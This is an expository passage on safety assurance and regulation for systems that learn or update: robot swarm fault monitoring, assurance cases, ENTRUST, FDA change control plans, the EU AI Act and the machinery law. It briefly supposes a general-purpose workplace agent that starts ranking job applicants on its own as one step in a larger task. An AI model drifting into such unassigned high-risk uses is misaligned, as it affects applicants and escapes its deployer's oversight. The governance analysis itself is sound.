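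Faults that come and go are harder to deal with. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a simulated formation of 200 robots. The probability of a fault was 0.1 most of the time and 0.35 during a 20-second burst. Detection improved when faults were more common. In the paper's example, it rises from 60% to 90%, but the rate of undetected faults hardly changes:

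0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04

0.35 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.035

Each undetected fault permanently increased the formation's error. Engineers should therefore judge a monitor by the number of faults it misses, because the percentage it catches can improve greatly without making the swarm safer.

### What a change does to an assurance case

An alarm is useful only if engineers know which safety claims it affects. An assurance case can record this, because it breaks a main claim into smaller claims and connects each to its evidence. Engineers often diagram the case in Goal Structuring Notation, which also shows each claim's assumptions and context.

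One safety claim is that the warehouse robot never exceeds 0.3 m/s when a person is within 2 m. The supporting argument is that the robot detects people at least 3 m away and needs less than 1 m to slow down. If it travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², it covers 0.15 m before braking and 0.54 m while slowing to 0.3 m/s, or 0.69 m in total. The argument also assumes that people are standing still and that the robot always has a clear view of at least 3 m.

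The table shows what three changes do to each part of the case.

| Part of the case | Retrained vision software | Brakes at half strength | New passage with a blind corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: at most 0.3 m/s within 2 m of a person | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Argument: detecting at 3 m and slowing within 1 m is enough | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Evidence: tests of how far away the robot detects people | Out of date | Valid | Valid |
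| Evidence: brake tests showing that it slows within 0.69 m | Valid | Out of date | Valid |
| Assumption: a clear view of at least 3 m | Valid | Valid | False |

Worn brakes raise the slowing distance to 1.23 m, which makes the claim false. Retraining may do no harm, but the claim is unsupported until someone repeats the detection tests. If a packer kneels round the corner in the new passage, the robot might not detect them until it is 1.5 m away. Repeating every test of the vision software and the brakes would not reveal this problem, because both still work as well as before.

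The argument remains valid after all three changes, so engineers can keep it and replace only what is out of date. Other changes would invalidate it. For example, if an update allowed the learned route planner to override the speed limiter, good perception and good brakes would no longer guarantee that the robot slowed down.

### AMLAS

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a six-stage development process with reusable patterns for the argument. Engineers first decide what the component contributes to the safety of the whole system, then turn this into requirements for the component. They collect data that suit those requirements, train the model, verify it, and check it again once it is part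 of the system. They assemble the argument alongside this work and can return to earlier stages, as in AERoS, the version for swarms.

For the warehouse robot, the first stage would establish that late detection could lead to a collision, and the second would produce the 3 m requirement. According to Chance and colleagues, AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. For the robot, performance might mean detecting people by 3 m in normal conditions, and robustness might mean doing so when they kneel or the lights are dim.

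*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the component that recognises pedestrians in an automatic emergency braking system. This produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which suggests how much may need to be checked again after an update.

AMLAS covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers and finish training before release. This includes locked models, whose developers can repeat the relevant stages for each new version. It does not cover a robot that learns every night. The robot's data, training and verification would change every night, and much of the evidence depends on human judgement, such as whether the data include enough kneeling packers. Most of the data it learns from in service also lack known answers. The first two stages would be less affected, because a person needs the same protection however the robot learned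 to detect them. AERoS also relies on evidence gathered before release.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard for evaluating autonomous products, connects monitoring to the assurance case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in serious doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

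Ordinary performance measures don't have this connection. A warehouse might track average delivery times and collisions, but slower deliveries don't contradict any safety claim, and a collision reveals a problem too late to prevent it. A useful indicator for the 3 m claim would be the share of people the robot first detects at less than 3 m, with a limit of, say, one in 10,000. Another could count how often the robot's view is shorter than 3 m, which would reveal the blind corner on the robot's first trip through the new passage.

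Monitoring indicators can reveal a bad update sooner than they can confirm a good one. Suppose a fleet encounters people 5,000 times a day. If an update raises late detections to one in 1,000 encounters, about five will occur on the first day. If the update is sound, engineers need 30,000 encounters without a late detection, or six days of operation, to be 95% confident under the 3/n rule that the rate is below one in 10,000. A developer who releases a new version every day would never reach that confidence for any version.

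Choosing indicators also reveals claims that are too vague to monitor. If engineers cannot think of any observation that would count against "the robot behaves considerately near people", they need to make the claim more precise.

### Software that completes its own argument

When an indicator crosses its threshold, people usually have to repair the assurance case. ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu and colleagues used for their simulated underwater vehicle, automates part of this work. Before release, engineers write an argument with gaps, which the vehicle's software fills each time it chooses a new configuration.

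The argument's main claim is that the vehicle satisfies its requirements at all times. It is supported by the claims that the current configuration satisfies the requirements and that the controller will find and install a suitable configuration if something changes. Before release, engineers can add the tests of the software platform and the proofs about the controller, including the one for the stopping rule described earlier. The evidence on measurements, energy and cost can only be added after release. When a sensor slows down and the controller chooses a new configuration, the controller adds that configuration and the results of its calculations to the argument, keeping the earlier versions for auditors.

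Calinescu and colleagues tested the vehicle in a 2,100-second simulation with a series of sensor faults and recoveries. In every case the controller chose the right configuration and produced a complete argument for it. A vehicle that kept its initial settings would have taken 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 m during the three faults, instead of the required 20. Leaving all three sensors on would have met this requirement but exceeded the energy limit throughout. In further experiments with three to six sensors and randomly chosen levels of energy use, the controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

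The controller also briefly switched degraded sensors back on to test whether they had recovered. The robot that stopped using aisle A after one spilled pallet needed a similar test.

The currency-trading system had to complete at least 90% of its tasks successfully and respond within 5 seconds on average. It switched between online services as they became slower or less reliable. Checking all the options took under 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and under 2 seconds for the trading system, which would skip the trade if the check took longer than 2 seconds. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

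The evaluation is good evidence that software can keep a safety argument consistent with its current settings, but weaker evidence that the arguments would satisfy an outside assessor, because the researchers judged them themselves, using guidelines from safety standards, and had not yet approached a regulator. They also had not yet tested the method in the real world, and they assumed that the requirements and the controlled system were correct.

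ENTRUST replaces the evidence in an argument but does not check the argument itself or its assumptions. If the label-reading robot used it, the software would insert a new success rate after every change in the camera or scanner. Each calculation would still assume that torn labels don't cause both sensors to fail, so every updated argument would contain the same mistake.

### Late answers, ageing monitors and too many arguments

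Some monitoring results arrive only after the version they describe has been replaced. Suppose a hospital screens 500 patients a month with diagnostic software and learns six months later which of them had cancer. If an update makes the software worse, the hospital will screen about 3,000 patients with it before the first results arrive. If the developer releases a version every month, those results will be six versions out of date.

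The hospital can watch faster signals, such as the share of patients the software flags, but that share could stay at 10% even if the software began flagging the wrong people. Giving some of the patients it clears an immediate second scan would be a better check. But if the software clears 450 patients a month and misses cancer in 1% of them, rescanning a random 5% would find one missed cancer about every four months, which is hardly faster than waiting. Twenty such hospitals pooling their results would find four or five a month. Where pooling isn't possible, the developer may have to release updates less often.

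Monitors also go out of date. Millard, Timmis and Winfield detected faults by comparing a real robot with a simulation of how it should move. The two drifted apart even when the robot was healthy, so they restarted the simulation periodically to reduce false alarms. Suppose a healthy robot drifts from its simulation by 1 cm a second, a robot with a weak motor drifts by 3 cm a second, and the alarm sounds at 20 cm. Restarting every 10 seconds works, because the healthy robot drifts only 10 cm between restarts and the faulty one would drift 30 cm. Restarting every 5 seconds hides the fault, because even the faulty robot drifts only 15 cm. If ordinary wear later raises the healthy robot's drift to 2.5 cm a second, it will set off a false alarm in every 10-second interval.

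Resetting the standard to match recent behaviour can hide a slow decline, just as comparing each update only with the last one can. If engineers reset the 4 m average in the CUSUM test every month, detection distance could shrink by 1 cm a month for years, and the test would rarely raise an alarm. They should also keep comparing the robot with its original standard. They can test the monitor by creating a known fault, such as limiting one robot's speed for an hour, and checking that the alarm sounds.

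If software updates safety arguments automatically, people may not have time to read them. If 1,000 robots each changed configuration five times a day, the software would produce 5,000 new versions of the arguments daily. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each could read 48 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take more than 100 reviewers.

Topcu and colleagues want assurance arguments to adapt continually in a way that is transparent to everyone concerned. Storing every version makes this transparency possible in principle, but doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the versions. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that human operators could approve major reconfigurations. Engineers would need to define "major" in advance, so that the adapting software could not determine which of its own changes need approval. One reasonable rule would let the software replace evidence within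 a range that people had already reviewed, but require a person to approve any change to a claim, an argument or an assumption.

Software can also help reviewers decide what to read. Each of the underwater vehicle's arguments includes a prediction of at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 m, so the software could count the actual measurements and send a reviewer only the arguments whose predictions failed. This works for claims that can be checked against events every few seconds. A claim that a robot will seriously injure someone less than once in ten million trips could be wrong for years before any evidence contradicted it, so people still have to examine the argument for that claim before they rely on it.

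## Approving future changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

A regulator can also examine changes before anyone makes them. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and the regulator approves the list and the tests together with the product. Later versions need no further approval if they stay within the list and pass the tests. For the warehouse robot, an assessor could approve future retraining of the vision software in advance, provided that every new version still detects people at 3 m in an agreed set of tests. An update that let the robot carry passengers would not be on the list and would need its own approval.

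The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such an arrangement a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change. The FDA proposed the plans in a 2019 discussion paper to deal with software that changes more often.

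Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers many kinds of device and lets a manufacturer make a change without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives guidance for devices that use AI. The agency issued a new version in August 2025 (FDA, 2025), which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The new version keeps the same three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

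### The three parts of a plan

In the description, the manufacturer lists each change and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes that are specific enough to test, so "improve the software" would be too vague. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on data from new patients, accept images from another make of scanner or add an input such as the patient's age. It also has to state how often it expects to make changes.

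The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. The company has to keep its test data separate from its training data and set the pass mark in advance. The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which helps prevent the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. The protocol also describes how the company will tell users about a change, update the instructions and monitor the device afterwards.

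If a new version fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance lets a company test again if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A mislabelled batch of test images would be a good reason to retest. But each extra attempt gives a bad update another chance to pass.

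In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose a plan allows a new scanner that produces slightly brighter images and lets the software flag fainter bright spots. Either change alone might raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%, but both together might raise it to 15%, because the new scanner would make many harmless spots just bright enough to flag.

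A plan cannot change what a device is for, so a tool that looks for signs of stroke could not start diagnosing brain tumours. The FDA also generally excludes changes to the conditions and patients a device is meant for, because it would find most of them hard to assess in advance. It may reject a change for a high-risk device that it would accept for a lower-risk one. A company that wants to alter the plan generally has to apply again. If the company departs from the plan, the device may legally become "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

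Section 515C also limits how other companies can use a changed device as a basis for comparison. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, a company must compare its new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise it could gain approval by matching a version that the FDA had never examined. The changed version can be used for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

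### An update to software that reads lung scans

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. The first version used only CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the first. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the company.

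The second version adds a neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version. To pass, the update had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The company also had to show that neither had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

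The researchers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Target | First version | Second version | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

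The update passed. The two versions gave different results for ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. The plan did not require an improvement, and its 10-point margin would have allowed sensitivity to fall from 41% to just above 31%, which would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients the software used to detect.

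The company had already used the same 300 patients to validate the first version. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues regard this as far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. It also makes the comparison more precise, because both versions are tested on the same cases. But a company that tries many versions on the same patients may pick one that does well on them only by luck. Suppose it tries ten versions that are no better than the first, and each disagrees with the first about ten patients. The chance that at least one of them will be right about eight or more of its ten is roughly 43%. The researchers report a single planned change, so this is more of a concern for later updates.

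The scans also came from two US centres and from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. A future version could pass a test on these patients' scans and still do badly with newer scanners. The FDA asks companies to explain how they will add to or replace old data, and a plan for frequent updates needs to explain this well.

In a separate study, some of the same researchers found that a version of Fibresolve also predicts deaths among patients with this kind of lung disease. Even if the software hardly changed, IMVARIA probably could not sell it for that purpose under this kind of plan, because predicting death is a different use from helping with a diagnosis.

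### Changes that are automatic or local

The FDA's guidance covers both updates that people install and updates that software makes to itself by retraining. The agency says it will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those changes. For example, software that warns nurses about patients whose condition is worsening might adjust its own alarm threshold, but only between two values the company has already tested. The FDA advises companies to discuss such plans with it before applying. When the guidance first came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were all locked.

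An automatic change is harder to approve because software also has to apply the protocol. If an update fails for an unexpected reason, such as half the images being upside down, no engineer is there to notice. The automatic approval policies that Feng and colleagues tested could do some of this checking, but they need a steady supply of correct diagnoses.

A company may also want its device to change differently at each hospital. The FDA then expects the plan to explain which local conditions justify a change, and the instructions at each hospital to describe the version in use there. Local versions could be valuable where scanners or patients differ, but they leave less evidence about each version. To check its own version, a hospital would need about 60 patients with the disease to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If 1% of the people it screens have the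 disease, it would have to screen about 6,000 people. A small hospital might take years to do this, so it may be safer with a version that many hospitals share.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used this option so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

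The researchers also checked whether each plan reported four elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. About 31 of the 43 reported all four. Around four did not report a list of changes, so a doctor using one of those devices might be unable to find out what the company is allowed to change. An element may be missing from the public summary but present in the plan the FDA reviewed, so these figures are better evidence about transparency than about the quality of the plans.

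Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and think there are barriers nobody has identified yet. Timing may explain part of it, since almost two of the three years they studied came before the final guidance. Some companies may also rarely make changes that need FDA approval. A plan is useful only to a company that can predict its significant changes well enough to specify the tests, and many may not know what they will want to change until their device has been in use for a year.

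### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

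Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed them. A robot that learned every night could therefore keep its approval as long as its changes stayed within the limits its provider had assessed.

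Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider has to describe those limits. A company could write that the sensitivity of its software "may vary", which would allow almost anything. It could instead promise that sensitivity will stay between 85% and 95% for every age group, which an outsider could check.

| | FDA plan | AI Act exemption |
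|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the planned changes? | The FDA | An independent body or, for many uses, the provider itself |
| How much detail does the plan need? | Three parts, which the FDA describes at length | The Act does not specify |
| May the system update itself? | The FDA will consider it | Yes, within limits set and assessed in advance |
| What if a significant change is outside the plan? | Usually a new application | A new conformity assessment |

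The first row matters most for systems outside medicine. A company that sells recruitment software normally does its own conformity assessment, so it would both write the limits on future changes and decide whether those limits were acceptable.

Until there are standards on the subject, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining medical software as a substantial modification if it altered clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. This strict approach protects patients from unexamined changes, but it could leave little for the exemption to cover, because companies usually retrain software to change its performance. If a provider had recorded an assessed range of performance instead of a single figure, it would be reasonable to exempt changes within that range. EU medical device law has no concept that corresponds directly to substantial modification under the AI Act, so a company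 may have to assess the same update twice under different tests.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, gives an example from recruitment. A vendor sells a retailer software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes would probably count as a substantial modification, and the retailer would take on the legal duties of a provider. The outcome is less clear if the retailer only uses a setting supplied by the vendor to lower the score needed to make the shortlist, which could change who gets an interview without changing any code.

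CERRE suggests that the European Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. It points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk above the level originally assessed. The guide doesn't require a company to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect. In June 2026 CERRE described the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and Khan and Saeed still treated the question as unsettled in September.

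Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for those products where the other laws already give equivalent protection.

### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop. The warehouse robot that stopped using aisle A after one spilled pallet was in such a loop.

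A similar loop could distort cancer screening. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include ten with cancer. Software randomly selects 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second for a scan. The scans will find about eight cancers in the first group and two in the second. If the software then learns from the number of cancers found in each group, the first group will seem four times as risky, and the software may send even fewer people from the second group next time.

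Developers could prevent this by having the software learn only from people who had a scan, since eight in 800 and two in 200 are both 1%. But that works only if patients in each group are chosen for scans at random. If doctors choose whom to scan, the software also needs results from some patients whom doctors would not otherwise have scanned. A plan that only limited how much the software could change each month would let the loop continue, because the permitted changes could add up.

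### A hospital with four connected systems

Both schemes approve changes to one product at a time. CERRE uses an imaginary hospital to show why this can be inadequate. The hospital has four AI systems from different companies, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
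- System C watches patients after surgery and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter limits for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's predictions.

The company behind System A recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and System A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. B and C now receive scores with a different pattern from those they were tested on, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

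For example, suppose the hospital operates on 10,000 patients a year and A used to rate 2,000 of them as high-risk. A had overestimated the risk for many elderly patients, and after the update it rates only 1,200 as high-risk. The other 800 now get C's looser limits. If 5% of them, or 40 patients, deteriorate each year, C would catch 90% of these cases with the tight limits but only 70% with the loose ones. The update therefore raises the number of cases C misses from four to 12 a year, even though it made A more accurate.

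Under the FDA's scheme, A's manufacturer has to consider how a change affects the rest of its own device, which would not normally include another company's alarm system. The manufacturer would tell the hospital about the update, but the hospital might not realise that C needed testing again. CERRE thinks the update would probably not be a substantial modification of A under the AI Act, and nobody has modified C. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This monitoring could reveal the problem, but only after C had started to miss patients.

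A's plan could prevent this by limiting how many patients an update can move between risk groups. With a limit of 2%, this update would have needed further checks because it moved 8%. A could also keep sending its old scores to B and C until their manufacturers had tested the new ones. C's manufacturer could include new versions of A in its own plan and specify how it would adjust the alarm limits each time.

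All of this depends on someone knowing which systems use A's scores. The hospital connected them, so it is best placed to keep a record of the connections. It could also run a silent trial of the whole chain by giving a copy of C the new scores and counting the alarms that change. CERRE leaves open how the companies and the hospital should divide responsibility.

### Agents with no assessed baseline

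In both schemes, a plan for future changes must start from a product that has been assessed for a stated purpose. General-purpose agents often lack this starting point. A company may give all its employees an assistant that can search files, send messages and run programs, without deciding what it is for. CERRE concludes that the rules on substantial modification can't apply to such a system in the same way, because there is no starting point to compare it with.

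Suppose some employees in the personnel department use the assistant to summarise applicants' CVs. Others ask it to compare candidates, and soon its comparisons influence who gets an interview. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, even though the company never chose to buy a ranking system. An agent may also start comparing candidates by itself as one step in a larger task. The Act makes a company responsible as a provider if the company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour.

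A company could create a baseline by approving the agent for one job, such as scheduling interviews. It might give the agent access to calendars and email but not to CVs, and test every new version on 500 scheduling tasks. It could also try 100 times to persuade each version to rank candidates, and reject any version that did so. Even if the agent refused every time, the company could conclude from the 3/n rule only that the agent would probably comply with fewer than 3% of similar requests. Denying the agent access to CVs would be better protection than the test.

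The plan would also have to cover the agent's memory, because notes alone made the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiments less safe. The company would need to retest the agent after a certain number of tasks, or limit what the agent may keep in memory. With all these restrictions, the plan would cover a scheduling tool built on a general-purpose model, but it could not cover the assistant that employees use for whatever they like.

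Even a product with a clear purpose can lose its baseline if it relies on another company's model. Khan and Saeed describe software that uses a supplier's general-purpose model to direct patients to the right kind of care. The supplier retrains the model, and the software starts to rank patients differently although its developer has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification and have the developer return to the last validated version while testing the new one. The developer can do this only if the supplier gives notice and keeps the old model available, so their contract should require both.

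### The case for and against advance approval

Supporters mainly argue that patients get improvements sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without such plans, reviews of frequent updates could create bottlenecks. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that bringing an improved algorithm into an authorised product could previously take years. Delay can also make care less safe, because a hospital may have to keep using software with a known weakness while the regulator reviews the correction.

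Advance approval also makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient test, because the company has to set the pass mark before it knows how the new version will perform. If it designed the test afterwards, it could leave out a scanner on which the new version did badly. This is an advantage over an ordinary application only if the regulator insists on a demanding test. The 10-point margin for Fibresolve shows that a pass mark can be fixed in advance and still be generous.

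The main objection is that the regulator approves a version that does not exist yet, so it can examine the method for making and testing that version but not the mistakes the version makes. The FDA does not intend to review changes again if the company has followed its plan, so it relies on the company to run the tests honestly and interpret them correctly. The tests may also become outdated as hospitals buy new equipment or treat different patients.

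A plan with narrow limits reduces these risks but is less useful. If Fibresolve's plan had allowed retraining only on more CT scans, IMVARIA could not have added the patient's age or lung function without a new application. A plan that allowed any new input would have let the company add data that nobody had considered, such as which hospital a patient attends. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns manufacturers not to treat a plan as blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

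The case for advance approval is strong when a company releases occasional updates for one clear purpose and can test them against reliable answers. It is much weaker for a device that changes itself at each hospital, where there may be too few cases to test any one version. CERRE proposes periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that these would raise companies' costs. Regulators could make such checks more useful by having an independent laboratory keep a set of recent cases that the manufacturer has never seen and test the current version on them every year or two.

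## Rules for changing machinery, aircraft, road vehicles and weapons

Medical regulators let a manufacturer describe future changes to a device and then make them. The machinery, aircraft, road vehicle and weapons sectors have had to decide separately whether a system may change itself in service, who approves a change, what engineers must retest and what the system must record. The EU's new machinery law, which covers the warehouse robot, deals with learning most directly.

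### Machines that learn

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It leaves weapons, aircraft and most motor vehicles to other rules, but it covers machinery mounted on a vehicle, such as a crane on a lorry.

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with a built-in system of that kind. A safety component, such as a sensor that detects someone in a robot's path, protects people but isn't needed to make the machine run.

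The preamble justifies this stricter treatment on the grounds that such systems depend on data, are hard to understand from outside, act autonomously and connect to networks. *Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of policy on robots, cites the researcher Tobias Mahler, who sees the wording as an attempt to future-proof the law. But the law doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour".

### Two readings of "self-evolving"

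"Self-evolving" can be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after release, or broadly, to cover any component that learned its behaviour through training, even if its parameters never change again. The table applies both readings to a person detector that a manufacturer builds into its own warehouse robot.

| Person detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with hand-written rules | Manufacturer assesses it | Manufacturer assesses it |
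| Locked neural network | Manufacturer assesses it | Notified body assesses it |
| Neural network that retrains every night | Notified body assesses it | Notified body assesses it |

The middle row matters most because most machine-learning components in use are locked. In *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), the testing company Intertek supports the broad reading, arguing that the danger comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells AI assurance and would gain customers under this reading, but the preamble gives its argument some support because a locked network, like one that keeps learning, depends on data and is hard to understand.

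Another passage in the preamble can support either side. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that its makers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A locked network could be read as exempt because it cannot learn in service, or as covered because nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. The preamble also describes machines that can learn new actions while they work, and the law requires manufacturers to assess the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. Both fit the narrow reading better, since a locked network doesn't evolve after it goes on sale.

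The law's ban on machines changing their own settings in ways that could be hazardous also supports the broad reading. Most changes to a person detector's settings could be hazardous, so on the narrow reading compulsory assessment would apply mainly to products that the law barely permits. This argument isn't conclusive, because legislators may have wanted an independent check on those products.

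At first, the choice will make less difference to companies that sell person detectors separately. These detectors are on a second list. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer may assess a product on this list itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (official European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the machinery law. A company selling a locked AI detector will therefore probably need a notified body in January 2027 on either reading.

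The broad reading may also affect few machines for now. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards organisations said that not many machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

### What the notified body examines

In their *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the notified bodies agree to assess only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine. This saves work but could miss problems in how the parts work together, such as the blind corner that no test of the person detector would reveal. The manufacturer must find these in its own risk assessment.

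A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, in which time a company that releases a new version every month would produce 60 versions. The company has to tell the notified body about any change that may affect compliance and obtain an addition to the certificate. It can instead choose full quality assurance, in which the notified body approves and inspects the company's procedures for design and testing. This suits frequent updates better, but the notified body may never examine a particular version.

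### Limits on what a machine may learn

Under the safety requirements in Annex III of the law, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The warehouse robot may learn a faster route, but it may not learn to pass packers at 1 m/s. Engineers could meet this requirement with a fixed guard around the learning software, as in runtime assurance.

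A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space". Whether the robot may use its shortcut behind the packing tables depends on how the manufacturer defined that space. If the manufacturer listed the permitted aisles, the robot may not use the shortcut. If it defined the space as the whole warehouse floor, the robot may, but the manufacturer should have considered the people who kneel there. A manufacturer can therefore give its robot more freedom to learn by defining a larger space, but it then needs a larger risk assessment.

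That assessment has to cover hazards from any evolution of the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee when selling it. It must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a whole. A company that sells a swarm of 20 robots and expects customers to expand it to 40 would have to consider how the larger swarm behaves.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond appropriately to people and tell operators what it is going to do and why. A robot that has just learned a new route might signal before it turns towards the packing tables. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe. The law does not specify whether this means stopping it, installing an update or restoring an earlier version. It would be reasonable to stop the robot at once and repair its software later.

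The machine must keep a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on safety-related decisions, but need to keep the data for only one year. If a packer reports an injury 18 months after it happened, investigators could find out which software version the robot was running but perhaps not why it failed to brake.

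The version log is less useful for machines that learn in service, because a robot that retrains itself overnight uploads nothing. A separate rule requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration. Manufacturers could remove any doubt by treating every new set of learned parameters as a new version. A manufacturer with 1,000 robots learning separately every night would then have to identify 365,000 versions a year, which is a practical reason to retrain the fleet centrally and less often.

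### When a changed machine counts as a new one

A machine needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is defined more narrowly than in the AI Act. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

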